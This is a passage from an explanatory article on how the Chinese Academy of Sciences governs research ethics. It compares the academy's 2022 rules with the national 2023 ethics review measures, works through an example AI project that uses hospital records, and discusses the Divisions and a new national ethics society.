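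The two committees also share people and staff. Two of the gene-editing article's authors worked for the bureau that serves the Divisions. CASAD's *Bureau of Academic Divisions* lists a department for consultation and think-tank work at the bureau, but none with ethics in its name. The Institutes of Science and Development, which support the advisory work, helped organise the 2024 ethics symposium. Since 2024 Hu has also led an advisory project for the Divisions on training leading scientists and engineers for the defence industry. Neither a study's topic nor its authors can therefore show which committee commissioned it. A funding note like the one on the gene-editing article is much better evidence, but the summary of Lin's study does not have one.

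## How it relates to the academy-wide committee and to CAS institutes

Review committees inside CAS institutes approve research there, under the supervision of the CAS Science and Technology Ethics Committee, which answers to the academy's Party group. The Science Morality Committee has no part in approving it. The Party group's rules of 12 October 2022 cover seven areas of ethics governance and name the bureaus responsible for each. The bureau that serves the Divisions shares responsibility for ethics research, violations and international exchange, but has none for setting up review committees, reviewing projects or supervising institutes.

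### How CAS supervises its institutes

Each institute, university or company that CAS runs is responsible for ethics in its own work. Under the 2022 rules, it must put a senior manager in charge of ethics and have staff to handle it. It must also set up a review committee if it works in life science and medicine, agriculture and the environment, artificial intelligence or other sensitive fields. The national Opinions specifically name life science, medicine and AI, so the academy seems to have added agriculture and the environment itself.

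An institute has one month to register a new review committee with the academy-wide committee. It submits the new committee's charter, working rules and members' CVs, and the academy-wide committee publishes the registrations it accepts. A registration is valid for three years. An institute without a registered committee may not take on projects in ethically sensitive fields, so registration is probably the academy-wide committee's strongest means of control over institutes.

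Each institute must also send the academy-wide committee's office a report on its ethics work by 31 January every year. If the report or an inspection shows a problem, the academy-wide committee can set a deadline for fixing it. It can take action against an institute that refuses, or refer the case to another department. The Party's inspection teams at CAS must also look at ethics and pass on any leads. The academy-wide committee reports to the Party group on the whole system once a year.

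The bureau mainly responsible for all this was called the Bureau of Supervision and Audit (监督与审计局) in 2022. According to the academy's report on its websites for the last quarter of 2025, CAS has since swapped "Supervision" and "Audit" in the name and renamed at least two other bureaus that have duties under the rules. The 2022 lists of responsible bureaus therefore no longer match the academy's organisation.

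### When CAS set up its ethics committee

CAS does not seem to have published a founding date for the academy-wide ethics committee. The 2022 rules refer to it as an existing body, and the AI researcher Zeng Yi lists a post from 2021 that seems to be on this committee. In April 2019, the CAS Research Morality Committee told biomedical institutes to set up ethics committees and explained how to run them. If CAS had had an active, dedicated ethics committee then, it would probably have left this task to that committee. The academy-wide committee was therefore most likely founded between May 2019 and the end of 2021, although it could be older if it was inactive in April 2019.

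The Research Morality Committee is more than ten years older. It is apparently the central committee mentioned in SciDev.Net's *New ethics guidelines for China's researchers*. The article is dated 27 February with no year, but it mentions the science ministry's 2006 rules on misconduct, so it was probably published in 2007. The code of conduct that CAS issued at the same time defined misconduct as falsification, fabrication, plagiarism or the abuse of research resources. By 2025 the committee was in its third term, according to headlines on the academy's supervision bureau website.

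Two of its notices show how its work has overlapped with ethics. The 2019 reminder told review committees to refuse applications for projects already under way or finished, and not to approve them retroactively when researchers submitted a paper. No individual could sign a review document without the committee's collective agreement, and projects that had passed review abroad still had to pass the institute's own review.

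The second notice, *关于在科研活动中规范使用人工智能技术的诚信提醒* (2024), covers AI use in research. Researchers may use AI to follow the literature or polish their language, but they must check the results and declare the use. The committee opposes presenting AI-generated data as experimental data and using AI to write peer reviews. Most of this concerns honesty, but the notice also warns against leaking personal data, which is an ethical issue.

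In principle, the ethics committee oversees the ethics review of projects before they start, and the Research Morality Committee deals with researchers who misbehave. The two overlap in practice, because when a researcher skips ethics review, the institute's research morality committee or academic committee investigates, rather than the review committee. CAS also manages research integrity and ethics governance together, and in 2025 it held a single annual conference on both.

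### The national measures of 2023

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) took effect on 1 December 2023. CAS was one of the ten bodies that issued them, and its institutes must follow them as well as the academy's own rules. The measures are much more detailed than the academy's rules about how a review committee works. A committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in ethics and law, people of different genders and someone from outside the organisation. At least five members must attend a normal review meeting, and two thirds of those present must agree to a decision.

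The measures also list the seven kinds of high-risk research that need a second review by outside experts. These include research that alters the genes of human embryos before implantation and clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces. The two entries that cover AI most directly are systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness, and highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk.

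The two sets of rules differ on several points of procedure:

| | Within CAS (2022) | Nationwide (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registering a review committee | Within one month, with the academy-wide committee | Within 30 days, on a national platform |
| Annual report | By 31 January | Before 31 March |
| Appeal against a decision | To the institute's committee, then to the academy-wide committee | To the committee that made the decision |
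| Second review of high-risk work | The academy-wide committee organises experts | A ministry or provincial department organises a panel of at least five experts |

An institute can register twice and send two reports, but it is less clear who should organise the second review. The measures assign this to the provincial authority or the State Council ministry in charge of the industry, and CAS is not a ministry. However, they also divide supervision by the organisation an institute belongs to, so CAS probably fills the ministry's role for its own institutes. If so, the academy-wide committee can keep organising the experts, because a supervising department may keep special provisions that are consistent with the spirit of the measures.

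Both the national measures and the Opinions require an organisation without a suitable review committee to use another organisation's. The CAS rules do not mention this arrangement, so a small institute without a registered committee may have to turn down sensitive projects.

Neither text seems to have been replaced. The ethics committee charter of the Suzhou Institute for Advanced Research, part of a university that CAS runs, still cites the 2023 trial measures as one of its bases. The institute adopted the charter in January 2026 and issued it that April.

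### An example: an AI project with patient data

If a CAS institute wants to train a model on the hospital records of 20,000 patients to predict who will need intensive care, the project needs ethics review because it uses personal data, even though the team will never meet a patient. The Suzhou institute's guide for applicants likewise requires review for projects that build models from existing patient records, and researchers must apply for it when they seek funding.

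The project leader first assesses the risks, then applies to the institute's review committee with the research plan, the sources of the data, the consent forms and an emergency plan. Under the 2023 measures, the committee checks whether the project handles personal information lawfully and whether the model meets standards of fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability. It normally has 30 days to decide. If only five members attend, four must agree. The committee can approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. The hospital that supplies the records may also have to review the project, although partners can agree to recognise one another's reviews.

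If the committee refuses a project, the project leader can appeal to it in writing. If that fails, the CAS rules allow a further appeal to the academy-wide committee. This second appeal helps CAS researchers, because the national measures would leave the final decision with the committee that had already refused.

If the committee approves a project, it should normally check on it within a year. The team must report changes that may affect the risks, such as adding records from a second hospital, and these changes may need a new review. If the team starts work without approval, the institute investigates the team for misconduct.

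If the system will also decide which patients get an intensive care bed without waiting for a doctor, the project probably falls under the entry for highly autonomous systems that affect health. The institute's approval is then only preliminary, and outside experts must review the project again, most likely under the academy-wide committee. Members of the institute's review committee may not take part. Two thirds of all the experts must support the project, and the institute's committee must base its final decision on their opinion. If the project goes ahead, the institute registers it on the national platform within 30 days and normally checks it at least every six months.

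None of these steps requires the Divisions' approval, but the Divisions could become involved in other ways. If the project leader is a CAS member and someone reports a violation, the complaint goes to the Science Morality Committee. That committee could also commission a study of medical AI or hold a symposium on it, and the resulting advice might change the norms that review committees apply. After a public scandal, under the 2022 rules, scientists would be expected to respond promptly, with CAS members in a leading role. Individual members might sit on the expert panel, but as specialists rather than as representatives of the Divisions.

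### The missing link between the Divisions and the institutes

Wang Yangzong's criticism that the Divisions have no direct link with the academy's headquarters or institutes applies to more than ethics. Wang argues that this separation limits what the Divisions can contribute to the academy's academic affairs, and wants them to have closer ties with headquarters and the institutes. After the Divisions turned to advisory work in 1984, CAS had no academy-wide academic committee until 2013.

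In practice the separation from headquarters is incomplete. The bureau that serves the Divisions also handles science popularisation for the whole of CAS and runs the office of the council for the academy's think tanks, according to the Divisions' Chinese website. Under the 2022 rules, it shares responsibility for forward-looking ethics research with five other bureaus and for international exchange with two. The research is meant to identify social risks and conflicts with existing rules before a technology spreads, and to propose ethical norms or legislation. Major CAS projects that raise typical ethical problems must include research on those problems, which gives the Divisions an opportunity to work with institutes.

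However, these tasks connect offices at headquarters, and Wang's point still largely holds for the institutes. The annual ethics reports go to the academy-wide committee, and the rules do not require it to share them with the Science Morality Committee. The Divisions could therefore study ethics without learning which cases review committees find difficult.

Closer ties could give the Divisions access to anonymised cases without a role in approving projects. That access would probably help their research more than an approval role would, and would leave them freer to criticise the review system.

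### The new ethics society

The Divisions now also share their research role with a body outside CAS, the China Science and Technology Ethics Society. Founded in November 2026, the society is a voluntary, non-profit association of researchers and organisations that work on ethics and governance. Fudan University's *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025) records that the society organised a forum on ethics in the age of AI in November 2025, while it was still "in preparation".

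The society's plans cover most of the Science Morality Committee's work other than discipline. Gao reports that it will study ethical problems in research, advise on standards, policy and legislation, take part in international discussions, and promote ethics education and scientific morality. The society held its first annual academic conference alongside its founding meeting, so China now has at least two regular national meetings on the subject. Mei Hong, the society's president, also spoke at the Divisions' 2025 symposium.

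The Divisions' advantage is their official advisory status, while the society can bring in more ethicists, lawyers and social scientists because its members do not have to be elected as leading scientists. The society may also be able to influence institutes more directly. The 2023 measures allow scientific associations to write norms and guidelines for ethics reviews in their fields, and *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (Wen Jinghua and Fan Xianglong, 2026) reports that the society intends to develop norms and standards.

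Such standards may be review committees' greatest need. At the society's first conference, Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that science ethics in China lacked action, not consensus. She thought ethical principles were hard to apply because they came without specific measures (Liu Yin, 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*). A review committee that has to judge whether a model is "fair" faces this problem, because neither the CAS rules nor the national measures give a method for measuring fairness.
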